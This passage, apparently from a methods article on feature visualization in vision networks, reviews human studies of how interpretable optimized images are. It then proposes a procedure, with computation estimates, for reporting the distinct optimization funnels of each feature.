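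The experiment also has a flaw, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should have reduced participants to guessing. Accuracy was still 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. Participants can apparently rule out the wrong photograph by working out what the unit does not respond to. Allowing for this moves ResNet-50 from slightly ahead of the transformer (83 versus 80 per cent) to slightly behind it. The scores for optimized images may be too high for the same reason.

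In a test by Colin and colleagues, participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and heatmaps for a sparse-autoencoder feature, then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. They had no wrong option to eliminate. On a scale where 50 is chance, median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's features but agreed least on what those features were. The analysis covered 377 people across both tasks. Everyone saw all three aids together, so the results do not show how much the optimized image helped.

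Newer methods produce clearer pictures. In the *VITAL* study, 58 participants tried to identify what a visualization showed. Without hints, the median similarity between their answers and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL's images than for those of other methods. But recognizing the class is a different skill from predicting how a unit responds to a moderately activating photograph.

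None of these experiments compared one image per funnel with several images from a single funnel. A researcher could do this by showing nine pictures to each of two groups of participants. One group's pictures would all come from the strongest funnel, while the other group's would be spread across the funnels. Both groups would then judge photographs from the 99th percentile.

### A proposed reporting procedure

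The following procedure is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested as a whole. It assumes the researcher has stated which activation, search space and penalty the searches use.

1. Run 50,000 photographs through the network and record the activation of every feature. For each feature, keep the strongest and weakest photographs and a few from the 95th and 99th percentiles.
2. Run 30 searches from random starts and 10 from varied photographs that activate the feature. Finish each search without random shifts or rotations.
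3. Merge near-duplicates and choose up to five results that differ clearly. Link them with four elastic bands, and run each band from two different starting paths.
4. Put results in the same funnel if the barrier between them is below a stated fraction of the peak height.
5. For each funnel, print the strongest image with its height, its share of the searches and its lowest known barrier to another funnel. If images within the funnel vary widely, print several.
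6. Beside each image, print the strongest photograph that led to the same funnel, and compare how the two activate earlier layers.
7. Run 10 searches for inputs that suppress the feature.

Thirty random starts have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given basin that captures about 10 per cent of such starts. For the imaginary feature that responds to fur and to a precise grid of dots, the report might look like this:

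| Funnel | Height | Random starts | Photograph starts | Relative barrier | Best photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 10 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 40% | 5.1 |
| Fur | 9.5 | 29 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 37% | 7.2 |

The last column adds that fur produces the stronger response among real photographs, although the dots have the higher peak.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of forward passes, which calculate activations, and backward passes, which calculate gradients. The table's figures are based on 512 steps per search, as Geirhos and colleagues used, and elastic bands with 10 moving points and 500 steps. They also include checking nine places in every gap along each finished band.

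| Step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 searches for strong inputs | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| 10 searches for suppressing inputs | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| 8 elastic bands | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Checks along the bands | 792 | 0 |
| Total for one feature | 66,392 | 65,600 |
| Total for 100 features | 6,639,200 | 6,560,000 |
| 50,000 photographs, shared by all features | 50,000 | 0 |
| Grand total for 100 features | 6,689,200 | 6,560,000 |

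Each round of training a network on ImageNet's photographs takes about 1.28 million forward and backward passes, so mapping 100 features takes about as much computation as five rounds. At an assumed 1,000 passes per second, the mapping would take just under two hours. Using a generator would take longer, because every pass would also have to go through the generator.

The elastic bands take up most of the computation, and one can skip them for features whose searches all converge to the same image. If half of the 100 features needed no bands, the number of backward passes would fall to about 4.6 million. The full procedure would still take too much computation to apply to every feature. For all 2,048 channels in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, it would need about 134 million backward passes, the same number as 105 epochs of training.
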